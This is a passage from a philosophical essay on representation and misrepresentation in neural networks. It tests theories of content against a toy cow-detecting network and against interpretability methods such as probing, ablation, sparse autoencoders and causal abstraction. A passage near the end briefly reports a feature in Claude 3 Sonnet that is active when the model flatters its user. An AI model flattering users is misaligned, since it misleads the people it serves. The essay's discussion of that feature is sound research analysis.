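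Artiga and Sebastián conclude that these accounts make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's state means. That is true if content is whatever shares the most mutual information with the state. It is not quite right about Usher's account, under which the cow unit had the same content at the riding stable as in the original collection. Under that account, if bees set off the frog's state 61% of the time, it would represent bees however common droneflies were.

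The dronefly problem remains, and someone could easily create it for a network by giving 50 horse photographs a faint pattern that always turns the unit on. The altered horses would trigger it 100% of the time, compared with 90% for cows. On Usher's account, if the altered horses belong to the collection and count as a candidate, the unit would represent them, and it would be wrong whenever it responded to an ordinary cow. A defender could exclude pictures made after training, but the training set could have contained such horses too.

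Usher's account also has trouble when several states represent the same thing, because it requires that no other state be as good a sign of that thing. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of seeing and hearing a moving object, when a state in the visual cortex and one in the auditory cortex may both represent its path. Suppose the network has another unit that is on for 190 cows and 10 horses. When this unit is on, the probability of a cow is 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the original unit, so on Usher's account the original unit no longer represents cows. Deleting the second unit would make the original represent cows again, even though the original would work just as it did before.

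States that really do represent either of two things raise the opposite difficulty. Rupert proposed that a state has disjunctive content if two kinds of thing trigger it about equally reliably, and much more reliably than anything else does. Artiga and Sebastián object that a state can also meet this condition when it represents only one kind and the system regularly mistakes the other for it. A unit that turns on for 60% of cows and 58% of horses might mean "cow or horse", or it might mean "cow" and be very unreliable.

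Artiga and Sebastián's last objection is that strong dependence does not explain why a state represents anything. Every unit has some best match among the candidates, even a unit that cannot affect the output because its outgoing weights are all zero. They suggest adding function to information, or perhaps replacing information with it.

### What training pushes a unit to do

A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure. In a thermometer, its function is to indicate temperature, so a reading distorted by pressure is an error. Dretske took up this idea in the 1980s. On his later view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can have that function even when it fails to perform it, just as a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

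Functions of this kind usually come from a history of selection. In Larry Wright's formula from the 1970s, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. For a hidden unit, one can work out what training favoured from the loss. Suppose the unit's output u goes directly into the scores for the three labels, with weights v_cow, v_horse and v_neither. The network turns the scores into probabilities p_cow, p_horse and p_neither with the usual softmax function, and the loss L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. For a horse photograph, the rate at which the loss changes as u increases is

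∂L/∂u = v_cow p_cow + v_horse (p_horse − 1) + v_neither p_neither.

Two networks might both respond to a photograph of a horse with probabilities of 0.6 for cow, 0.3 for horse and 0.1 for a third class. If a unit's weights to these classes are 2, 0 and 0 in the first network, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation u is 1.2, so gradient descent pushes u down. If the weights are 2, 2 and 0 in the second, the derivative is −0.2, so gradient descent pushes u up. The unit's response to the horse therefore makes the first network's output worse and the second's better. In the second network, the unit helps to separate both animals from everything else, and other units have to tell cows from horses.

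The two networks could have the same table of 1,000 photographs, but training would favour "cow" in one and "cow or horse" in the other. This partly answers Fodor's objection about the fox, because what a unit did during training can differ from what training pushed it to do, and the calculation doesn't involve anyone's intentions about the unit. People's intentions do affect the labels, but the labels concern only the output. The answer is only partial because the derivative depends on the weights to later layers, which also change during training.

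A push of this kind may not be enough to confer a function. Wright conceded that his formula also covers a man who grips an electrified pole and cannot let go. His grip lets the current flow and the current maintains his grip, but letting current flow is not the grip's function. Most defenders of such theories therefore require selection. Natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce at different rates. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network by calculating the effect of a small change, without trying out alternatives.

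Philosophers had already widened selection to cover learning. Dretske allowed that conditioning can confer functions, and Justin Garson has argued that selection can consist in keeping some things and discarding others, even if nothing reproduces. Gradient descent seems close enough to these processes to qualify, since the weights have their final values because of how earlier changes affected the loss. But not everything a unit does has a function, just as the heart's thumping sound is a side effect of pumping blood. For example, a unit with outgoing weights near zero receives almost no gradient from the loss, so its responses may be left over from its random initial weights.

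Dretske's own version has trouble here because he kept his strict notion of indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing can be selected for doing something only if things of its kind have already done it, and Fodor doubted that states which later misrepresent would often have indicated perfectly while they were being recruited. The cow unit never indicated cows perfectly, because horses also activated it throughout training. Gradient descent requires only that the unit's responses lower the loss on balance, so a theory of function for networks needs a weaker relation than Dretske's.

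### Cows, grass and bacteria

Appealing to a unit's function does not immediately settle whether it represents cows or grass when every cow in the collection stands on grass. Dretske faced the same problem with bacteria that use internal magnets to swim down, away from oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. That looks like an error if the function of their magnets is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Similarly, a unit that tracked grass in that collection would have lowered the loss exactly as much as one that tracked cows.

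Dretske responded in 1986 that a creature can determinately represent a thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. His reason was that such a creature has no fixed list of intermediate signs that its state could represent instead. Loewer pointed out that an animal's list becomes fixed when it dies, because its learning ends. For a network with frozen weights, the list is fixed as soon as training ends. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement as a condition on having content at all.

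Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer of a representation, the system that uses it. The content is the condition that has to hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way. If the unit's consumer is the part of the network that produces labels, that condition seems to be that there is a cow, because people labelled the photographs by looking for cows and grass helped predict the labels only because cows were standing on it. Responding to an empty meadow would then be an error. Karen Neander puts more weight on how the state is produced and what the producing system has the function of responding to. If training shaped the unit to respond to green texture, her approach would favour grass as the content, and responding to an empty meadow would not be an error.

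Nicholas Shea combines information with task functions, and thinks this kind of account applies equally to deep neural networks. Harding describes a task function as a robust behaviour of the whole system that selection or learning has stabilised. In reply to critics, Shea explains that task functions determine which outputs count as successes, and that correct representations help to explain those successes. If the network's task is to label animals, the content "cow" can explain both why it usually succeeds on cows and why it labels some horses "cow". The content "grass" would explain why it fails on the beach, but explaining its successes in the meadow would also require the fact that the cows were there.

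### Predicting the next token, or something more?

An activation in a language model can have a more specific function than helping to predict text, even though the pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, but hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is how they contributed to reproduction. Lakretz and colleagues found units that track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If such a unit is in its "singular" state after "The boys near the car", it makes the correct verb less likely, so training would tend to make that state less likely in this context. We can therefore say that the state falsely represents the subject as singular.

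The model's output is harder to call false. If a perfect predictor gives "greet" a probability of 0.7 and the text continues with another word, the loss is high but the predictor has made no mistake. A high loss on one token therefore does not show that any activation misrepresented something.

Later stages of training introduce different standards. Suppose most training documents that mention Australia's capital wrongly name Sydney. An activation that leads the model to write "Sydney" then helps it predict the text. If engineers later train the model to give true answers, the same activation makes it fail. Harding notes that the two stages have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also stabilises functions. Harding also reports Mollo and Millière's suggestion that the later stages encourage models to perform tasks that involve the world.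 To test representations, Harding stipulates the task, so whether an activation misrepresents depends on the task stipulated.

### The same weights by chance

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment challenges theories that derive content from history. A bolt of lightning hits a swamp and, by sheer chance, rearranges the matter there into an exact physical copy of a living man. The copy behaves exactly like the original but has no history of evolution or learning, so these theories imply that his internal states have no content when he first appears.

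A small random network can match a trained one by chance. Suppose a unit receives two bits, and we draw each weight at random from −1, 0 and 1 and the bias from −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Exactly one of the 36 combinations, with both weights 1 and the bias −1.5, gives a unit that is on only when both bits are 1. A trained unit could have the same weights and bias. A chance duplicate of the cow network is extremely improbable, but if one existed and both networks were shown a horse, they would do the same arithmetic and print the same label, and only the trained network would misrepresent the horse as a cow.

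A network with the same weights as a trained one lacks the relevant history, and so is a Swampman, only if nobody trained it, copied it or chose it for its performance. If engineers copy trained weights to another computer, the copy has those values because of the original's training. If they generate a billion random networks and keep the one that labels animals best, they have selected it for what it does, even though they didn't use gradient descent.

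Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first. According to Landau and Keren, he thinks content can develop once Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. A network with frozen weights cannot learn in this way, but its users might keep it because it works. That could stabilise the network's behaviour as a whole, though not necessarily the role of any particular unit.

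Heemskerk avoids the need for a history by using Robert Cummins's notion of function, on which a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole system. The chance twin then has the same functions as the trained network. The usual objection is that a part cannot fail to perform its function if that function is just what it actually does. Heemskerk argues that such functions do allow misrepresentation. Some philosophers who favour them define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. On that definition, the unit's response to horses would be abnormal in the original collection, where only 20 of the 200 photographs that turn it on show horses, but normal at the riding stable, where most of them do.

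### Models that agree with one another

Landau and Keren draw partly on the disjunction problem to object to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models are converging on a single underlying reality. They argue that comparing activations across models cannot explain why an internal state represents one thing rather than another, or distinguish a correct representation from an error.

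Two networks trained on the grass collection might both place images of cows in meadows close to images of empty meadows, and images of cows on beaches far from either. The two networks' activations would then be very similar. Their similarity scores would be the same whether their states mean "cow", in which case they make the same mistakes, or "grass", in which case they are both right.

Landau and Keren acknowledge a more modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever produces their data. This reading does not require settling what the states represent. They also suggest that the chance similarities found by Gröger and colleagues give the disjunction problem practical consequences, but chance similarity and the disjunction problem are separate problems. Shuffling the inputs can correct for chance similarity, but the link between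 cows and grass in the training photographs is real, and shuffling would not show whether a state represents cows or grass.

### Does a representation have to be able to misrepresent?

Harding's third criterion for representation is that misrepresentation must be possible. To test whether an activation misrepresents a property, Harding proposes changing the activation so that suitable probes give more probability to the property's true value, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the output then improves in the expected way, the activation misrepresented the property. For example, if BERT rejects the sentence about John's waltzes because an activation represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing that activation to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

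Misrepresenting a property differs from not representing it at all. A layer misrepresents a property only when its activations carry information about that property in general but the later layers read a particular activation wrongly. Harding allows the cause to be either a fault in the earlier layers or a change in the kind of input. Philosophers who follow Neander's approach usually count only errors caused by a fault as misrepresentation.

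The test can distinguish between the labels "cow" and "cow or horse" for the cow unit. When a horse turns the unit on, the researcher switches it off. If the unit's outgoing weights are 2, 0 and 0, the probability of "horse" rises and the output improves, as expected if the unit had misrepresented the horse as a cow. If the weights are 2, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as before, the output gets worse, which fits "cow or horse".

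Yetman rejects the criterion that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A driver whose map of Toronto is right about the highways and wrong about everything else can do as well as anyone by staying on the highways. A driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. Yetman concludes that the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure, so the criterion is unnecessary. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false.

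The maps show that a representation can be wrong without causing a failure, which is a problem for any test that only checks whether outputs improve. They do not show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong, since the map with the wrong streets is wrong even if nobody drives down them. The example of knowledge is also less damaging than it looks, because Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. A belief that amounts to knowledge is true, but a belief with the same content could have been false in other circumstances.

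Yetman's own conditions are that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The cow unit carries information both about whether there is a cow and about whether there is a cow or a horse, and a network that labels animals could exploit either. Meeting the four conditions therefore doesn't settle whether the unit's activations for the 20 horses are mistakes. Yetman explicitly leaves open what language models represent.

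## Must the network use the information?

A street map of Toronto carries information about where the streets are, and also about which inks the printer had in stock. Yetman argues that the map represents the streets and not the ink, because only the layout of the streets affects how a driver gets around.

An activation can also carry information that affects nothing. Suppose the weights from the cow unit to the next layer are all set to zero. The unit still responds to every photograph as before, so it carries the same information on every definition of information considered so far. But removing the unit would not change any photograph's label, so the content "cow", if the unit had it, could never explain a label. For this reason, many philosophers hold that a state has content only if the system uses the information it carries.

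### Information, usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues sort the concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | It depends statistically on some feature | Correlations | Which of many correlated features it represents |
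| Usable | The information bears on a task, or a plausible decoder could read it | A linear probe | Whether the system ever reads it |
| Used | It affects behaviour or later processing | Changing the state | Its exact content and format |

The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, has passed tests at each level. Its activity depends on whether someone is looking at a face, and a linear decoder can read this from brain scans. Stimulating the area electrically makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities.

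Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because they suit different projects. An engineer who wants to control a robotic arm from brain signals can work with activity that correlates with an intended movement even if that activity doesn't drive any muscle. Showing that a system uses information is harder than showing that it could, and may still not settle what the activity represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents.

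A system can also use good information badly. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which distort the view, at first reaches to one side of objects. Baker and colleagues point out that the person's visual system still carries usable information about where the objects are, and that the mistake arises in how the person uses it to guide the hand. Researchers who study only what they can decode would miss this mistake.

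### Harding's ablation test

Harding gives three criteria for representation: the pattern of activations carries information about a property Z, the system uses that information, and an individual activation h(s) could misrepresent Z. Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories can adapt, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. To establish use, Harding requires a researcher to reduce the information and see whether the system does worse.

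The test starts with probes that are plausible stand-ins for how the later layers might read the activation. The researcher looks for a change a, which turns h(s) into a(h(s)), that makes every successful probe g for Z less certain:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))).

This ablation must also leave the predictions of probes for every other property Y almost unchanged. Harding measures the difference between a probe's predictions before and after the ablation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical, and requires it to be close to zero. The researcher then runs the later layers on the altered activation. If the output gets worse in the way one would expect from losing information about Z, the system was using that information.

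For example, a language model predicting the verb after "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating information about the subject's number changes these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", its predictions may be worse, but they still agree with the subject in number, so the intervention probably disturbed information about tense.

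Switching a unit off may not be an ablation in this sense. A well-calibrated probe's prediction about cows has an entropy of 0.47 bits when the cow unit is on and 0.17 bits when it is off, so switching the unit off makes the prediction more certain. To remove the information, the researcher would have to set the unit's output to an intermediate value at which the probe gives a probability near one half.

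If the ablation misses a format that later layers can read, the output will not change, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information. The requirement to consider all plausible probes prevents this mistake, and Harding suggests meeting it by training several probes and treating them as a sample. The control on other properties prevents the researcher from wrongly concluding that the network does use the information when the output gets worse because the ablation removed something else.

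However, no one can control for every other property. One property of a photograph is whether it belongs to A, the set of images that turn the cow unit on. If the unit can only be on or off, no change to it can affect what it indicates about cows without also affecting what it indicates about A. Harding responds by controlling for a finite list of properties that appear in plausible explanations of the behaviour. This is reasonable in an experiment, but the researcher has then excluded A before the test begins.

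Two properties on the list can also be inseparable. The labels for "cow" and "grass" are identical in the collection where every cow stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass, so a probe trained for one is also a probe for the other. Ablating "cow" would then always change "grass" too. Harding recommends testing on inputs that have one property without the other, such as photographs of cows on beaches. If the correlation in the training data still makes it impossible to change one without the other, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

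Yetman objects that these criteria tie a representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it would also help explain a journey between any two other points in the city. Similarly, if a network represents cows, that should help explain what it does in every task where cows matter. Researchers could answer much of this objection by repeating the ablation in several tasks.

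### Changing the activation instead of the photograph

Ablation, like Cohen and Meskin's (S\*), relies on a counterfactual. (S\*) concerns what the unit would have done if the photograph had not shown a cow, whereas Harding's test concerns what the network would output if the activation were changed but the photograph stayed the same. The unit with zero outgoing weights always fails Harding's test, even though it usually satisfies (S\*).

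A unit can also affect the output without carrying information. Suppose another unit has large outgoing weights and outputs 5 for every photograph. Setting it to 0 might change most of the labels, but the unit carries no information about the photographs because its output is the same for all of them. An effect on the output can therefore show that the network uses a unit's information only if the unit carries some.

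Changing the activation directly avoids the dispute about which photograph without a cow is closest to the original. But many altered activations would make the probes less certain, so we still have to choose one. Harding suggests choosing one close to the original activation, because a large change could produce an activation unlike any that the network normally computes. The later layers might then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to cows.

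Back-up causes were fairly harmless for (S\*), but they become a problem again here because use is a causal notion, and a cause can produce an effect that something else would otherwise have produced. If a later unit compensates whenever the cow unit fails, ablating the cow unit leaves the label unchanged, even though the cow unit produced that label in the original run. Harding recognises that back-up mechanisms can hide an effect in this way. One suggestion is to check for changes in the next layer's activation instead of the final output, using the model's own output layer to convert that activation directly into a prediction.

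### Early attempts to remove and replace information

Iterative null space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to remove a property from activations. It trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions that the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what is left, repeating these steps until linear probes can no longer detect the property. If the model then does worse at its task, the property seems to have mattered.

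Harding points out that this method removes both too little and too much. It removes too little because a nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards. To see how it removes too much, suppose an activation is (2, 1), a probe for "cow" uses the first number as its score, and a probe for "outdoors" uses 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. Both scores are 2, which the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability of 0.88.

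| Activation | Probability of "cow" | Probability of "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the original | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1), after projection | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| (0, 2.5), after a controlled change | 0.5 | 0.88 |

Projection sets the first number to 0, which removes "cow" but also weakens "outdoors". If the label changes, either change could be the cause. Also raising the second number to 2.5 keeps "outdoors" at its original strength, but moves the activation further from the original. Controlling for other properties can therefore conflict with keeping the change to the activation small.

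Researchers can also replace an activation with one from another input. For example, they might run a model on a sentence with a singular subject but insert the activation from a matching sentence with a plural subject. This seems to change only the subject's number, and the model really produces every inserted activation. But the method assumes that the model represented the other sentence correctly, and Harding notes that researchers cannot take this for granted when testing for representation. The method also requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, which are hard to find outside simple examples.

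The best-known early evidence of use came from a model trained on the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. Yetman reports that 99.99% of its moves were legal. A second version, trained on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, reached 99.98% on a test that included them, so memorised games cannot explain its success. Probes could read from the activations which squares held black and white pieces, and an intervention supported the same description. Chalmers recounts that when the researchers altered an activation so that a black piece on one square became white, the model produced moves that suited the altered board.

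In 2022, Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that was crucial for a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They edited the model so that it answered "Rome" instead, and it then also advised travellers to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method had not found a robust representation of the proposition. The edit changed how the model responded to one wording and some related ones, which is less than we would expect from changing a belief.

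Research on whether models have beliefs has faced the same gap. In 2023, two groups trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and one group described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann answered that the probes did not generalise well, and that a state is not a belief unless it drives behaviour that suits its content. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with new data sets and interventions designed to show that the model used the information the probes detected.

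### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of looking for. Sparse autoencoders produce candidates without such a list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation, turns it into a much longer list of numbers of which nearly all are zero, and reconstructs the activation from that list. In effect, it writes each activation as a sum,

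h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₖvₖ,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction and fᵢ says how strongly that direction is present. Interpretability researchers call the directions features and try to label each one.

Chalmers describes a 2024 application of autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge constantly. Roughly the same label therefore fit both the inputs that activated the feature and its effect on the output, although other bridges could also activate it.

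For many features, the inputs that activate them do not match their effects on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly for sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. A researcher would label the feature "business competition" from the inputs alone or "war" from the outputs alone. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

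Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how common such mismatches are in about 12,000 features from four language models. Some features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, and others were single neurons. A language model described each feature from different kinds of evidence. The usual method used the texts that activated the feature most strongly. Another used the words whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature. A third, which needs much less computation, multiplied the feature's direction by the model's output weights to see which words it favoured.

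The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model then tried to identify which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

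Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs usually did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15–30%. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which neurons labelled from their inputs had no causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

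The output test holds a feature at a high value for every token, which rarely happens in ordinary use, so the effects it measures may differ from the feature's normal effects. Even so, a label based only on activating texts is a poor guide to a feature's effects.

Some of the features had seemed "dead", meaning that no known input activated them. An account based on frequencies cannot give such a feature any content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions based on outputs to find inputs that activated some of these features. A feature's effects can therefore be evidence of what activates it.

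### Scrambling the information

Another way to test use is to leave each state as it is and break its connection with the world. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, base a definition of meaningful information on this idea. They scramble some of the correlations between a physical system and its environment, and compare how well the system keeps itself in existence with and without the scrambling. They call this the system's viability, and measure it by how low the entropy of its states remains.

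One of their examples is a bird that hides food in a forest and remembers where. If we move such birds to random forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places and more of them die within a year, so the correlations between memories and hiding places have a high value for the birds. Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many rocks crumble within a year, so the correlations between rocks and fields have almost no value. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

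Kolchinsky and Wolpert separate meaningful information from the rest by looking for the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged. The correlation that survives is the semantic information. The semantic content of a system's state is the probability of each state of the environment given that system state, after this scrambling.

Applied literally, the definition seems to classify a trained network with the rocks, because its weights stay on a disk whether or not its activations match the photographs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the researcher choose the timescale, and over a longer period engineers might delete a network that performs badly. But then the meaning of an activation would depend on a company's decisions about which networks to keep.

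The method still works if we replace viability with success at a task. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever the cow unit is on and "no" whenever it is off. If its task is to say whether there is a cow, it gets 960 of the 1,000 photographs right. Shuffling the unit's states among all the photographs reduces this to about 680. But shuffling them only among the 800 photographs without a cow leaves 960 right, because it only changes which of those photographs get a wrong "yes". If the task is to say whether there is a cow or a horse, the network gets 800 right, and shuffling the states among the 400 photographs of animals still leaves 800 right.

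| Task | Bits that matter, out of 0.53 | Probability of cow, horse and neither when the unit is on, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cow? | 0.49 | 0.9, 0.025, 0.075 |
| Is there a cow or a horse? | 0.32 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the original collection the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. For the first task, shuffling erases the unit's tendency to respond more to horses than to other photographs without a cow, because that tendency does not help. For the second, it erases the difference between cows and horses. The same unit therefore has different content in the two tasks, and the content fits each task. This improves on using information alone, which does not settle whether the content is "cow" or "cow or horse". However, the content is still a set of probabilities, so it is not false when the photograph shows a horse.

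Kolchinsky and Wolpert object instead to theories that assign a goal from outside, because the information then has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal and not for the system itself. They chose viability to avoid this. They also reject accounts based on natural selection, since they want meaning to depend on how a system works now and not on its history. A network that labels photographs has no obvious goal of its own in their sense, so anyone applying their method to it has to take the goal from its training or its users.

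### Content from a role in an algorithm

Showing that a network uses some information does not show what the network does with it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that an internal state gets its content from its role in an algorithm the network carries out. This proposal requires an account of when a network carries out one algorithm instead of another, which they take from the theory of causal abstraction.

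Their main example is a puzzle from psychology. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. A simple algorithm has three steps:

- B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the faces match, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer C is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂, and "no" otherwise.

A network implements this algorithm if some mapping τ translates its states into values of the algorithm's variables, and the translation still holds when someone intervenes. In symbols,

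τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, H is the algorithm, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as changing the algorithm directly.

Suppose a network codes the two shapes as x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are 0 when the shapes match, and one of them is 1 when they differ. Given different shapes and matching faces, the network answers "no". A researcher sets both units to 0, the values they would have had for matching shapes. Under the algorithm, the answer should become "yes". If it does, and the other interventions also have the expected results, the two units together play the role of B₁, and the state in which both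 are 0 has the content that the shapes match.

This reasoning assumes, as Geiger and colleagues explicitly state, that the inputs already stand for shapes and faces and that the output already means "yes" or "no". Their account therefore explains the content of a network's internal states in terms of the content of its inputs and outputs. A separate account has to explain how the inputs and outputs got their content.

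Single units in trained networks seldom correspond to the variables. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no group of units that matched B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on this puzzle. They did find a match after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions that involved many units.

The disjunction problem also arises here. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as matching. This looks like misrepresentation, but an algorithm that includes the exception describes the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues reply that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may explain more, particularly if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

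### How a free choice of mapping trivialises the account

So far we have not limited how complicated the mapping may be. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to all 16 combinations of two shapes and two faces, with a different activation for each, and never compares anything. We can still label each activation with four values: the first shape, B₁, the first face and B₂. These values determine the input, because the second shape follows from the first shape and B₁, and the second face follows from the first face and B₂.

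To "set B₁ to 1", we replace the current activation with the one whose label differs only in B₁, which is the activation for an input with a different second shape. The network answers every input correctly, so its output is what the algorithm predicts. The mapping therefore passes every test, even though the comparison of shapes happens in the mapping and not in the network.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). If mappings can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that meets some modest conditions. As Geiger and colleagues summarise them, the network must perform the task correctly, be large enough to hold the algorithm, and lose almost no information from one layer to the next. Sutter and colleagues also tested nonlinear mappings on networks with random weights,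 measuring how often swapping in values from another input changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The rate reached over 80%. A high rate is therefore weak evidence about how a network performs the task unless the mapping is restricted.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, for the same reason that Harding favours linear probes. A rotation is linear, so the network trained on the puzzle still qualifies. But some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store its symbols nonlinearly, using the size of a vector to mark a symbol's position. A linear mapping would miss what these networks do. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case yet in a large pretrained language model. Linear mappings can also overfit, as linear probes can.

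One could instead allow only mappings that pick out natural parts of the network. This would exclude the mapping for the memorised answers, but it requires a definition of "natural" that does not depend on already preferring one algorithm. One could also require that states have suitable content before they are assigned to an algorithm. That might help to identify algorithms, but it cannot explain content, because it presupposes the content that the algorithm was meant to supply.

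The most promising restriction is that a mapping must predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose someone solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we then replace the faces with arrows that point up or down. If they were comparing the items in each pair, they should succeed with arrows too, provided they can tell the arrows apart. The mapping for the memorised answers has no entry for arrows, so it predicts nothing. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

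Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm some mapping can find in it, even if the mapping fails in new cases, because we can use even a contrived mapping to control the output. They deny only that all these algorithms are good explanations. This weakens the link between implementation and content. If content depends on which algorithm explains best, it also depends on which new cases someone wants to predict. A person interested in only the 16 original combinations would have no reason to reject the contrived mapping.

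### Combining information and use

Chalmers argues that most theories of mental content draw on two kinds of principle. Information principles tie a state's content to what it correlates with upstream under suitable conditions, while use principles tie it to the downstream processing and behaviour that the state drives. Information works well for perception, as with cells that respond to edges, but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, which have no characteristic appearance for a state to correlate with. Use principles handle these concepts better, because having a concept of addition involves adding things up, but they often leave more than one possible content.

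Interpretability methods divide in the same way. Probing relies on information, while the Eiffel Tower study relied almost entirely on use. The Othello experiment is more convincing than either alone because it used both. The probe narrowed down the content to a particular piece on a particular square, and the intervention gave a reason to attribute that content to the model by showing that the model's moves depended on it.

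A network can also use a feature that doesn't have the content its label suggests. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers notes that a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may be part of a disposition to flatter without representing flattery.

The two principles are easy to combine when they agree or when each adds detail to the other, as with the feature for war in business settings, but harder to combine when they conflict. If the cow unit's outgoing weights favour "cow" and "horse" equally, the closest match upstream is still "cow", but downstream the unit functions like a state that means "cow or horse". A theory that appeals to both information and use has to specify which takes priority in such cases, and Chalmers does not propose a rule.

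## Are a language model's activations about the world or only about text?

The cow network received photographs, which recorded light from real cows. A language model receives sentences from people who may be mistaken, lying or writing a novel. Harnad (1990) asked how someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since each definition leads only to more Chinese words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same question about neural networks, whose vectors seem to lead only to more vectors. The problem is whether these vectors can be about anything outside the text, regardless of how human readers interpret them.

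Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text cannot learn how words relate to the world. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never connected the word with a coconut.

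### From the world to the activation

Suppose there are 1,000 bridges, half of them open and half closed. Someone has written a one-sentence report on each, and the reports are right 90% of the time. A unit in a language model is on for 90% of the reports that say "open" and off for 90% of those that say "closed". Its errors are independent of the writers' errors. The unit then matches the true state of

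0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of the bridges. The first product covers the cases where both the writer and the unit are right, and the second covers those where two errors cancel out.

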